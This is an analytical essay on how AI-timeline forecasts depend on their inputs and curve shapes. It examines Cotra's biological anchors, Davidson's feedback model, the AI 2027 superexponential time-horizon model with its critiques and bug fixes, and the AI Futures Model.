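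Only one of Hobbhahn's disagreements, the slower fall in hardware prices, pushed the date later. He withdrew it in December 2023 because his price figures had ignored the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips use. A critic could reasonably suspect that he had looked for reasons to expect AI sooner. Hobbhahn anticipated this and wrote that he had listed his disagreements before adapting the model, and that "I did NOT only collect disagreements that lead to shorter timelines". He added that he would have argued for a later date if they had pointed the other way.

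His word is the main evidence for that, but two details fit it. He included the hardware disagreement even though it worked against his conclusion, and he published an "independent impression" with a median of 2041, five years later than his best-guess run. But intuition did have some influence, and he was open about it. He listed among his reasons that AI was moving faster than he had anticipated and that people who work on it full-time tend to expect it sooner. He also ran an aggressive version, in which AI needs a tenth of the brain's computation and short horizons get 40% of the weight. It gave about 2032, and he later said that even this was too conservative for him.

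Hobbhahn also objected that the model represents the halving times for prices and algorithms as "static singular values", when each should be a range that can change over time. The published spread of dates therefore leaves out a large source of uncertainty. In the worked example, a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP and fixed fourfold growth give a single date, 2040. If growth is equally likely to be 2.5-fold, fourfold or tenfold, the same requirement gives 2050, 2040 or 2032.

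Matthew Barnett had already made this criticism in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. He acknowledged that Cotra had run a sensitivity analysis with conservative inputs, but pointed out that her main forecast left out that uncertainty. Barnett thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic, so he expected the correction to make the forecast later as well as wider. A commenter replied that extra uncertainty should also raise the probability of AI by 2030, since it adds probability to both ends of the distribution. Barnett and Hobbhahn found the same flaw even though Barnett favored a later date than Cotra's and Hobbhahn an earlier one, so it is hard to dismiss the criticism as a way of arguing for shorter timelines.

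### Why most of the anchors hardly matter

Nostalgebraist's complaint that Cotra's model was a wrapper for Moore's law is a claim that its result is sensitive to the forecast of computing prices. When nostalgebraist assumed that computers never improved after 2020, the model still gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100, compared with 78% under Cotra's price forecast. Nostalgebraist, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, says the remaining chance depended on Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress.

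Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, never entirely understood nostalgebraist's objection about Moore's law. He sees continued hardware progress as a background assumption, like assuming that no meteor hits Earth first, and thinks the model is still useful for calculating a date from it. Unlike the meteor assumption, though, this one required Cotra to choose a rate, and she had computation prices falling faster than recent data showed. The objection is stronger for late dates than for early ones, because her price trend makes computation only 16 times cheaper by 2030 but a million times cheaper by 2070.

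Alexander also reports that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the central one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimates. The rough calculation for this medium-horizon anchor gave 2045, compared with a published median of 2052. The seven-year difference is small compared with the forecast's range, which runs from 2031 at the 10% mark to beyond 2100 at the 90% mark.

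One critic says the date depends on a couple of inputs. The other critic's finding supports this, since it shows that most of the model's famous inputs can be removed without much effect. The extra anchors lie on both sides of the central one, so they widen the spread of dates without moving the median very far. Without them, the median depends on one central requirement and on how fast effective compute grows. The median therefore depends on far fewer independent inputs than one would expect from a model with six anchors.

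Alexander's test works only because it removes high and low anchors together. Rough calculations with Cotra's inputs put the date in the mid-2030s if the short-horizon anchor is correct and in the early 2060s if the long-horizon anchor is. A modeler who shifts weight toward one end can therefore move the median by many years. Alexander adds that the differences between horizons matter little compared with algorithmic progress. That is true at the 10.7-fold yearly growth Epoch AI has estimated, which would close the gap between the short and long anchors in well under a decade, but not at the growth rates Cotra used.

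Changing one input at a time can miss an important one, as algorithmic progress shows. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress could lower the medium-horizon requirement by at most a factor of a thousand. Changing her two-year halving time to the 16 months measured for image classifiers still makes the requirement affordable in about 2045, because it has reached that limit by then at either rate. Removing the limit alone moves the date to about 2042, and making both changes moves it to about 2039. Without the limit, then, the shorter halving time moves the date by about three years.

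### Davidson's model and the effect of feedback

Cotra's model doesn't include AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added this effect in its Full Takeoff Model. The model estimates when AI could readily perform all cognitive tasks, meaning that organizations could profitably put it to work within a year of trying.

At each small time step, the simulation calculates effective compute by multiplying the efficiency of AI software, FLOP per dollar and the money spent on the largest training run. Effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods is enough for 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them. AI takes over its share of research on software and chips, so both improve faster and effective compute is larger at the next step.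 AI also raises economic output, which leaves more money for training.

Suppose AI has taken over a share x of tasks. People can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). If many more AIs than people work on the automated tasks, output can rise further, but the tasks left to people limit the increase. Using Davidson's estimate of this bottleneck, output is multiplied by at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight. He applied the same logic to research, with extra limits for the equipment and experiments that researchers need.

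Davidson fitted his equations to past data and estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and about five doublings of the FLOP a dollar buys. He also assumed that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, investment in software research grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and in chip research by 17% instead of 4%.

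The median date across the 10,000 simulated runs in Davidson's report was 2043.3, about ten years earlier than the 2053 he gave for Cotra's model. Later accounts sometimes give his result as 2040. That figure may come from his single run with best-guess inputs, which gave 2044, or about five years earlier if AIs can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer.

Feedback accounts for only part of the ten years. Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of requirements nearly unchanged but also allowed for larger training budgets and longer thinking. Comparing single runs, he attributed about six years to help from earlier AIs and about two to faster growth in spending, while other changes pushed the date back.

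| FLOP to train AI for all cognitive tasks, 2020 methods | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 2062 | 2050 |

Changing the requirement by six orders of magnitude moves the date by 19 years in Cotra's model and 12 in Davidson's, so the feedback appears to make the requirement matter less. But Davidson also changed the gap between the computation needed to automate 20% of tasks and the computation needed to automate all of them, which he set at three, four and six orders of magnitude in the three rows. If the final requirement stays the same, a wider gap makes the date earlier, because AI starts helping sooner.

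The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. Davidson estimated about two orders of magnitude from comparisons of brain size and intelligence, and about five from the improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He settled on four and thought anything from one to eight plausible. The new mechanism makes the model more realistic, since AI can help with research, but it also gives the modeler another free choice that can move the date.

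Varying several inputs at once requires a judgment about how they are correlated. Suppose spending, prices and algorithms each add 0.2 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute, give or take 0.1. Crossing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude then takes roughly 16 to 28 years if the three errors are independent, because they partly cancel, and 13 to 40 years if they all go in the same direction. Davidson assumed that fast growth in one kind of AI investment usually comes with fast growth in the others. He suspected he had made his correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results.

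He also threw out combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, and drew new ones. This is called conditioning, in which modelers keep their starting probabilities but use only the runs that match an observation. Conditioning lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

Even with all these components, the compute requirement had a large effect on the date. When Davidson lowered its median from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, got about 2030 from the model with his own inputs. Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that software efficiency for advanced AI would double only every 2.5 years, and he estimated that a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years. A later rerun with measured growth also gave 2030, according to Astral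 Codex Ten.

Davidson ranked his inputs by their effect on how long AI takes to go from 20% of tasks to all of them. The requirement came first and the gap second. A small gap shortens that period but delays the final date, so checking a forecast of arrival requires ranking the inputs by their effect on the arrival date.

### What a wide range of dates shows

Forecasters who did not help build Cotra's model have moved its date even further than Hobbhahn did. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about computing prices, spending on the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of image classifiers. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model and left her training requirements unchanged. The median moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The date ranged from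 about 2065 with the most aggressive set of answers to after 2100 with the most conservative.

Slower growth in spending made the biggest difference. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, compared with about 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast. They also expected computing prices to fall more slowly, halving every 4.1 years. Algorithmic progress halved the compute requirement faster in their forecast than in hers, every 1.6 years, but this did not offset the slower changes in spending and prices. Her ceilings on algorithmic progress are probably part of the reason, since at that pace the medium-horizon requirement would reach its limit of a thousandfold reduction in sixteen years.

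Cotra's equations have given median dates from about 2032 to after 2100, depending on whose inputs are used. This strongly supports the claim that her model is flexible. Readers can accept the equations without accepting 2052, and those with no view of their own on spending or the requirement are relying on Cotra's judgment.

A spread this wide is much weaker evidence that Cotra steered the result. It comes from disagreement about the inputs, which would exist whether or not she favored a particular date. It should still raise the suspicion, but only slightly, because a narrow spread would have left her little room to steer the result by choosing inputs.

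With the superforecasters' answers as inputs, Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organizers asked them directly for that probability, their median answer was 3.75%. Hadshar thinks they would probably have rejected some of the model's assumptions, and the questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly. Still, they clearly had not chosen their answers to make her model match their own forecast.

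A narrow range of dates doesn't rule out tuning either, because the builder usually decides which inputs vary and by how much. Cotra's main forecast held the growth rates fixed, so its spread of dates didn't show how much those rates mattered. Readers learned how much they mattered when other people changed them.

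## Questioning the shape of the curve in the AI 2027 forecast

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs but not its equations. If the builder picked a doubtful equation, every run uses it, and the resulting spread of dates doesn't reveal the problem. The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 is a good example, because its date depended heavily on whether AIs' time horizons grow exponentially or superexponentially.

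### Two curves through the same points

Suppose an analyst measures the best AI's time horizon every six months for two years. One modeler fits an exponential curve to the results, in which the horizon doubles every six months. Another fits a superexponential curve, in which the first doubling takes seven months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Months since first measurement | Measured horizon | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
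|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 6 | 28 minutes | 30 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 12 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 18 | 113 minutes | 120 minutes | 106 minutes |
| 24 | 240 minutes | 240 minutes | 238 minutes |
| 48 | n/a | 64 hours | About 500 hours |

Both curves pass within 8% of every measurement, and the uncertainty in actual time horizons is much larger than that. But the exponential curve takes 98 months to reach ten years of work (20,000 hours), while the superexponential curve takes 57. At 70 months, the superexponential curve reaches infinity, and the exponential curve has reached about five months of work.

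A modeler who chose the exponential curve and varied its doubling time from 5.5 to 6.5 months would get a range of 90 to 106 months. That range looks fairly firm, but it is far above 57 months.

### Extending a trend and adding up gaps

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, a forerunner of the Automated Coder. The system had to do any coding task the company's best engineer could do, 30 times as fast, and be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer.

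They modeled this in two ways. The simpler version extends the trend in time horizons measured by METR, a research group that tests AI abilities. In March 2025 the best public AI had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months over 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months since 2024, and the two forecasters settled on 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, which is 16.3 doublings away. Jurkovic thought a month and a half of work would be enough, which is about ten doublings away.

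If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α months.

Lifland and Jurkovic set α at 0.1, which makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last. Lifland's 16.3 doublings then take 37 months, compared with 73 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, exponential growth 45%, and a slowing trend 10%. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%.

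They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research. Lifland put the uplift to algorithmic progress, the factor by which AI assistance speeds it up, at about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists, with a smooth rise in between. Algorithmic progress made up half of all AI progress in the model, and the other half, growth in compute, did not speed up. A rough calculation with Lifland's central values suggests that this feedback halves the wait for a superhuman coder, which would then arrive around the end of 2026 on the superexponential curve and in mid-2028 on the exponential one. His published median for this version, August 2027, falls between the two.

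The second version, which Lifland preferred, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The modeler estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, then adds time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for AI to handle projects that take people about a month, 3 for larger codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, 3 for parallel projects and company-specific skills, 7 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. These are months at the 2024 rate of progress, so the research speedup shortens them. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch entered their own estimates into the same structure.

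| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending time horizons | August 2027 | 2027 | n/a |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### A wait that can't exceed 45 months

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. One of the main targets was the superexponential formula. However many doublings are left, the wait can never exceed T ÷ α, because the later doublings take almost no time. With the central values, that limit is 45 months. Titotal rearranged the formula to give the horizon after t months, which comes to

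horizon = 15 minutes ÷ (1 − t/45)^6.6.

Under the formula, the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, and its value for 2030 is a complex number. Titotal granted that a formula can break down eventually and still be a decent approximation for a few years, but wanted strong evidence before relying on such an unusual one.

Commenters had already noticed that when the starting horizon was 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, with everything else unchanged, the most likely date was still in 2026 and the median moved only to 2035. One commenter, Peter Johnson, argued that the superexponential runs alone largely determined the median. This happens because, under the formula, the roughly 36 extra doublings needed to get from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes add more than thirteen years to the exponential curve but only eight months to the superexponential one, before any research speedup.

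Lifland at first replied that a move from 2027 to 2035 was large, but then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written in late 2025, argues that if doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a longer doubling time. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore shift the whole curve to the right. Following the curve back to a 15-nanosecond horizon gives a doubling time of about 16 years, which puts the infinite horizon more than 160 years away.

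This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't help with ordinary measurement error. If METR had the doubling time right but the true horizon was a quarter of the measured one, the exponential curve would reach Lifland's requirement nine months later, and the superexponential curve less than two months later. So if growth is superexponential, the measured horizon has little effect on the date, and the required horizon matters less too. Raising the required horizon from Jurkovic's month and a half to Lifland's ten years adds 28 months under exponential growth but less than eight under superexponential growth.

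Nobody had measured α, and its value matters a great deal. Reducing it to 5% lengthens Lifland's superexponential wait from 37 months to 51, and raising it to 15% shortens the wait to 28. The April model fixed α at 10% in every superexponential run. Titotal objected especially strongly to this because the simulation varied many less important inputs.

In the gaps version, the RE-Bench data had no direct effect on the forecast date. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0, and it reached their target of 1.5 in 2026. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve leveled off near the scores AI had already achieved and never reached the target. The simulation instead used date ranges that the forecasters had entered in the code themselves, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for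 Jurkovic.

The AI Futures Project defended the assumed ceiling by pointing out that METR's own reference solutions had shown that much higher scores were possible. It also defended using judgment to adjust the fitted date. But it largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no purpose, which it blamed on a lack of time.

### Running the curve backward

Titotal also ran the model backward from 2025 to see whether it matched the past. The model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. For earlier years the model's speedup multiplier fell below 1, which would mean AI assistance had slowed researchers down. With this speedup included, the superexponential curve fitted METR's past measurements badly, and the exponential curve fitted them somewhat better.

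The AI Futures Project traced much of the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant to subtract 1 from the uplift, let the remainder grow smoothly and then add the 1 back, so that the uplift could never fall below 1. The code skipped the subtraction, so the uplift halfway to a superhuman coder was 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this alone made the median date nine months later.

Correcting the research speedup also changed which curve looked better. The superexponential curve now matched the past well, and the exponential one missed the three earliest measurements by more than before. The AI Futures Project admitted that the good match was largely luck, because nobody had checked it before publication. It added that a backward test on so few noisy measurements should not count for much either way. That seems right, since a single correction was enough to reverse the ranking of the two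 curves.

A graph on the *AI 2027* website made the fit harder to judge. It showed METR's measurements beside a steeply rising curve that the simulation had not produced. The caption stated that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, although the model used 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and including them would have made the fit look worse. When measurements of new AIs fell near the curve, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, presented this as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo said it was far too early to tell.

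The AI Futures Project apologized for the graph and later found another bug in it, but pointed out that a typical run of the real model had lower horizons in 2025, so the new results would have looked even better against that run. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that the graph flattered the forecast, but readers who used the graph to judge the model were still relying on a curve that misrepresented it.

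### Six curves and their dates

Titotal then fitted two curves directly to METR's eleven measurements. The first was the superexponential formula, with α at 8.4%. In the second, the logarithm of the horizon followed a quadratic, so growth kept accelerating but the horizon never became infinite. Both curves had three adjustable parameters and fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second gave a horizon of a few months.

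To show how much freedom a modeler has, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which measurements to trust.

| Assumed growth in time horizons | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, starting from the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential curve with research speedup | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
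| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

Titotal did not endorse any of the six curves or consider them equally likely. Some ignore the oldest measurements, and the ten-hour ceiling is arbitrary. Still, the five curves that reach Lifland's requirement do so on dates spanning nearly nine years. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that people can draw many different lines through the data.

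Later measurements have not settled which curve is right. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* later reanalysed METR's task results, with GPT-5.2 included, and found that four shapes fitted equally well. The 95% range for when horizons pass 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits the same kind of data with a curve that levels off.

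*Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* proposes a curve with the same form as titotal's rearranged formula, in which the horizon goes to infinity on a fixed date. A reader replied that the analysis contained a serious error and that its conclusion was the reverse of the truth. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, however, argues that superexponential growth in horizons at a 50% success rate is already well under way.

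### Why the forecasters expect growth to speed up

Several curves fit the measurements, so the case for superexponential growth depends mostly on arguments about how AI ability develops. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic pointed to the shorter doubling times since 2024 and suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also claimed in a footnote that companies were releasing AIs sooner after training them, which would make the trend steeper. Titotal showed that this effect would mean the underlying growth was slower than it looked, and Lifland withdrew the claim.

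Titotal considered the recent speedup weak evidence for a superexponential trend, because it could also be a one-time gain or a move to a faster exponential. Johnson suspected double counting. If AI assistance was already speeding up research, as the model assumed, that might explain the shorter doubling times without any such trend. Lifland replied that these were separate effects and that a model should include both. The effects are separate, but the same few measurements can't fully support both.

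The AI Futures Project later relied mainly on another argument, which METR had made when it introduced time horizons. Because horizons are measured in human working time, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI can be built with finite effective compute, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

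In April the forecasters had been unsure of this, because success rates might keep falling as tasks got longer. Lifland became more confident after considering a human coder sped up 100-fold, who could make 100 attempts at a task in the time an ordinary coder makes one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the coder can recognize a correct result, the overall success rate is about 87%, however long the task is. The group now thinks it should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

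A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman AI only needs a horizon longer than anything one person could do in a lifetime, which is very large but finite. An exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time would go from 15 minutes to a 40-year career in just under seven years. The AI Futures Project considers a huge but finite horizon possible, though less likely.

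Superexponential growth need not reach infinity on any date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example dA/dt = A log(A), in which growth keeps accelerating but A stays finite at every date. In the example of the two modelers, a similar curve has a first doubling that takes 63/9 months, followed by doublings that take 63/10, 63/11, and so on. This curve also passes within 8% of all five measurements. It reaches ten years of work after 67 months, ten months later than the other superexponential curve, and never becomes infinite.

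The argument from infinite horizons also leaves open when growth would become superexponential. Horizons could grow exponentially until AI can do most coding work and switch to faster growth only afterward, in which case the change would hardly affect the forecast. The AI Futures Project doubts that the change would come so late. It reasons that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning, breaking up the work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these should improve at many long tasks at once.

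Titotal wasn't convinced, because at the central values the curve takes only about five weeks to go from a thousand years of work to ten thousand, even without a research speedup. Titotal asked what could make an AI so much more reliable in five weeks of ordinary development. General skills might explain some of it, but no one has observed AI at anything like those horizons.

The forecasters picked this simple function without spending much time on alternatives. Lifland later tested it against his intuitions by estimating how hard different doublings were without knowing what his answers would imply for α. Comparing increases measured in hours with increases measured in weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. A single value of α was therefore too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones. He found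 no better function that was equally simple, so the group kept this one, with α at 8%, in the model that replaced the April version in December 2025.

METR (2026) accepts that horizons will eventually grow superexponentially but warns that the newer model is highly sensitive to the exact form of that growth, on which there is little data. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing that 8% to zero moves the newer model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

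### What changed in June 2025

Lifland had revised the April model, mostly because of Johnson's suggestions, before titotal's critique appeared. He dated the revision May 7 and made it public in June. The median moved to February 2029 in the time horizon version and to March 2030 in the gaps version.

| Change | Months added, time horizon version | Months added, gaps version |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to research | 13 | 8 |
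| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 | 2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of research labor | 0 | 4 |
| New forecast of compute | 0 | 2 |
| Uncertainty about α | 1 | 1 |

The entries don't add up exactly to the overall shifts of 18 and 15 months, partly because each comes from a separate batch of random runs.

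The biggest shift came from changing an equation so that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress, as in Davidson's model. AI assistance therefore speeds up research less than before. Titotal had complained most about the fixed α, but letting it vary moved the median by only a month. Values above and below 10% largely cancel out, and all of them still produce a curve that reaches infinity. Someone who looked only at that row might conclude that the superexponential assumption was unimportant.

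The revision also gave superexponential growth a 25% chance of applying from the start and a much larger chance of starting at a longer horizon. Titotal estimated that about 90% of runs would now become superexponential eventually, and saw no justification for the delayed start. Lifland justified the delay by saying that the argument for superexponential growth is stronger for long tasks. He found it plausible that going from 100 years to 1,000 is easier than going from one day to ten, but was less sure about going from one week to ten. The delay makes the model fit this argument better, but it also leaves the modelers free to choose the probability of a change at each horizon.

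### Mowshowitz's verdict

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the dispute point by point. He agreed with titotal that the April model should have treated more of its inputs, including α, as uncertain, though he noted that this makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. He also accepted the objection about release delays, thought the research speedup needed reworking, and agreed that the gap estimates were mostly guesses. He thought the nanosecond example exposed a flaw, but one with little practical effect, because nobody believed that AI's real horizon was nearly that short.

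Mowshowitz was more troubled than titotal by an inconsistency in the requirements. In the first version, Lifland and Jurkovic differed about 80-fold on the horizon a superhuman coder needs, but in the second they gave identical ranges for the lower threshold.

He rejected several other objections. The ceiling on RE-Bench scores made no difference to the forecast, so he saw no need to justify it. He thought it obvious that doublings eventually take almost no effort. He also didn't expect the superexponential curve to match old data, since the change it describes is supposed to happen mainly in the future. But if the curve doesn't have to fit old data, a good fit can't count in its favor, and the 40% to 45% chance that the forecasters gave it depends almost entirely on their conceptual arguments.

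Mowshowitz favored something like the simpler version, with wide uncertainty about when superexponential growth begins and how strong it is. His own median was substantially later than 2027, but he concluded that the objections changed how soon a superhuman coder might arrive, not the basic picture. According to the AI Futures Project, fixing everything that titotal and Johnson had found, along with a few smaller problems, moved Lifland's median in the time horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

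## Comparing a detailed model with a simple one

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project stopped repairing its April model and replaced it with one that has 33 inputs, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Six weeks later Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, modeled much the same process with eight inputs in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The two models give dates only a few years apart. Adding detail can leave a modeler with fewer choices, because she has to derive quantities she used to guess, but it can also introduce new choices in places where few readers will look.

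### Three stages and a feedback loop

The AI Futures Model has three stages, which all use the same equations. In the first, AI takes over coding until an Automated Coder exists, so the date of the Automated Coder depends on this stage. In the second, AI catches up with the best people in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It is then a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a leading AI company no longer needs any human researchers. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence.

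The forecasters derive the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs from METR's time horizons, rather than entering it directly. They first run the simulation as if AI gave researchers no help, which yields an amount of effective compute for each date. They match the measured horizons to those amounts, which gives a trend in horizon against effective compute instead of against time. Then they extend the trend to the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs and read off the effective compute at that point.

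Lifland put the required horizon for an Automated Coder at 125 years of work. In April he had required only ten years for a superhuman coder, even though a superhuman coder has to be faster and cheaper to run. Kwa thought that even three years was far more than necessary. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too much and set his own requirement lower.

The model also needs an estimate of how much coding AI can automate before it can automate all of it. The automated share of coding tasks follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. According to the AI Futures Project, three choices determine this part of the model: today's coding uplift, how the difficulty of coding tasks is spread out, and the level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives, which comes from the time-horizon trend. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so that it actually reaches 100%.

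Automation then feeds back into progress. As in Davidson's model, people can concentrate on the tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI does half of all coding and is plentiful enough never to hold up the work, total coding labor rises 2.8-fold instead of twofold, because the model allows a little substitution between tasks. But doubling the number of coders doesn't double the speed of a project, so the model takes the square root, which leaves a factor of 1.7. Experiments also need chips, so their output rises by less. Multiplying this output by the researchers' taste gives total research effort, which raises software efficiency, although each gain is harder to get than the last. This increases effective compute, which lets AI do a few more tasks at the next time step.

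In the April model, the forecasters guessed the uplift at the start and end and drew a smooth curve between them. The new model calculates the uplift along the way, which removes that choice. But the forecasters now have to choose the degree of substitution, the penalty for working in parallel, the ceiling of the automation curve and how much a shortage of chips limits research. An AI company could measure some of these, for instance by testing how much slower its research goes with a tenth of the chips. Others are little better than guesses. The forecasters' 90% range for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times.

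### Where the five years came from

With every input at its median, the time horizon version of the April model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicts one in December 2031. Each date comes from a single run, and the AI Futures Project warns that such a date can differ considerably from the median of many simulated runs. The gap also depends on which April curve is used. The January 2027 date assumes, as the new model does, that time horizons grow superexponentially. The April model's exponential curve gave September 2028, just over three years before the new model's date.

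The AI Futures Project breaks the five years down as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Revised inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year | New measurements (0.6 years), the rest judgment |
| Smaller effect of AI assistance before a superhuman coder exists | 2 years | Corrected errors and a less optimistic curve |
| Slower growth in compute and human labor | 1 year | New forecasts |
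| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year | Filled a gap, with the size of the effect judged |

The two years in the second row have two causes. The April model left out diminishing returns to software research, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the growth of software efficiency forever. The forecasters hadn't realized they were assuming this. The April model also had too much uplift in the years before a superhuman coder. Half of that excess came from the bug in its uplift curve, and the other half from a choice of curve that the forecasters now consider too optimistic.

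The AI Futures Project does not say how much of the two years came from each of these causes. Errors would account for one year if the full two years came from the uplift curve, and for both if they came from diminishing returns. New measurements explain another 0.6 years, because horizons at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the April inputs implied. (The calculation left out a strong result that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had just achieved at a 50% success rate.) The remaining 2.4 to 3.4 of the five years came from new judgments and from adding what the April model had omitted. The forecasters wrote that better modeling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

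Researchers need chips to test ideas, so few people would defend leaving experiment compute out of a model. But how much limited compute slows research is a matter of judgment.

All four changes made the date later. A series of judgment calls in one direction can be a sign of tuning, but here the explanation is at least partly innocent. Both errors in the second row came to light during the 2025 dispute over the April model, and anyone can check them. A reader who accepts those corrections but expects compute to keep growing fast can subtract the one year added for slower compute growth and keep the other changes. Readers could not do this if a forecaster had simply moved a guess from 2027 to 2031.

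### One input that moves the date by two decades

Kwa found that changing one of the 33 inputs can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This input, the successor to the April model's α, determines how much less effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes than the one before. Lifland sets it at 8%.

A simplified calculation shows why it has such a large effect. Suppose the best AI began 2026 with a horizon of half an hour, the first doubling takes 5.5 months (Lifland's median), and effective compute grows at a steady rate.

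| Horizon required | Each doubling 8% easier | Every doubling equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 10 years of work | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| 125 years of work | Mid-2030 | Late 2034 |

The full model widens these gaps. In it, compute and hiring grow more slowly after about 2030, so any doublings left by then take longer. With the website's original settings, cutting the 8% to 1% moved the Automated Coder to January 2040, and instead lengthening today's doubling time to 9.5 months moved it to December 2039. METR measures horizons regularly, so an error that large in the doubling time would soon show. But we can't tell from existing measurements whether the other input should be 8% or 1%.

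In the table, the shape of the curve and the required horizon can also offset each other. Someone who expects exponential growth and a required horizon of one month gets an earlier date than Lifland does with 8% and 125 years. The physicist who objected to infinite horizons held roughly the first view. The AI Futures Project replied that an exponential trend with a lower requirement was reasonable, and that users could enter it into the model.

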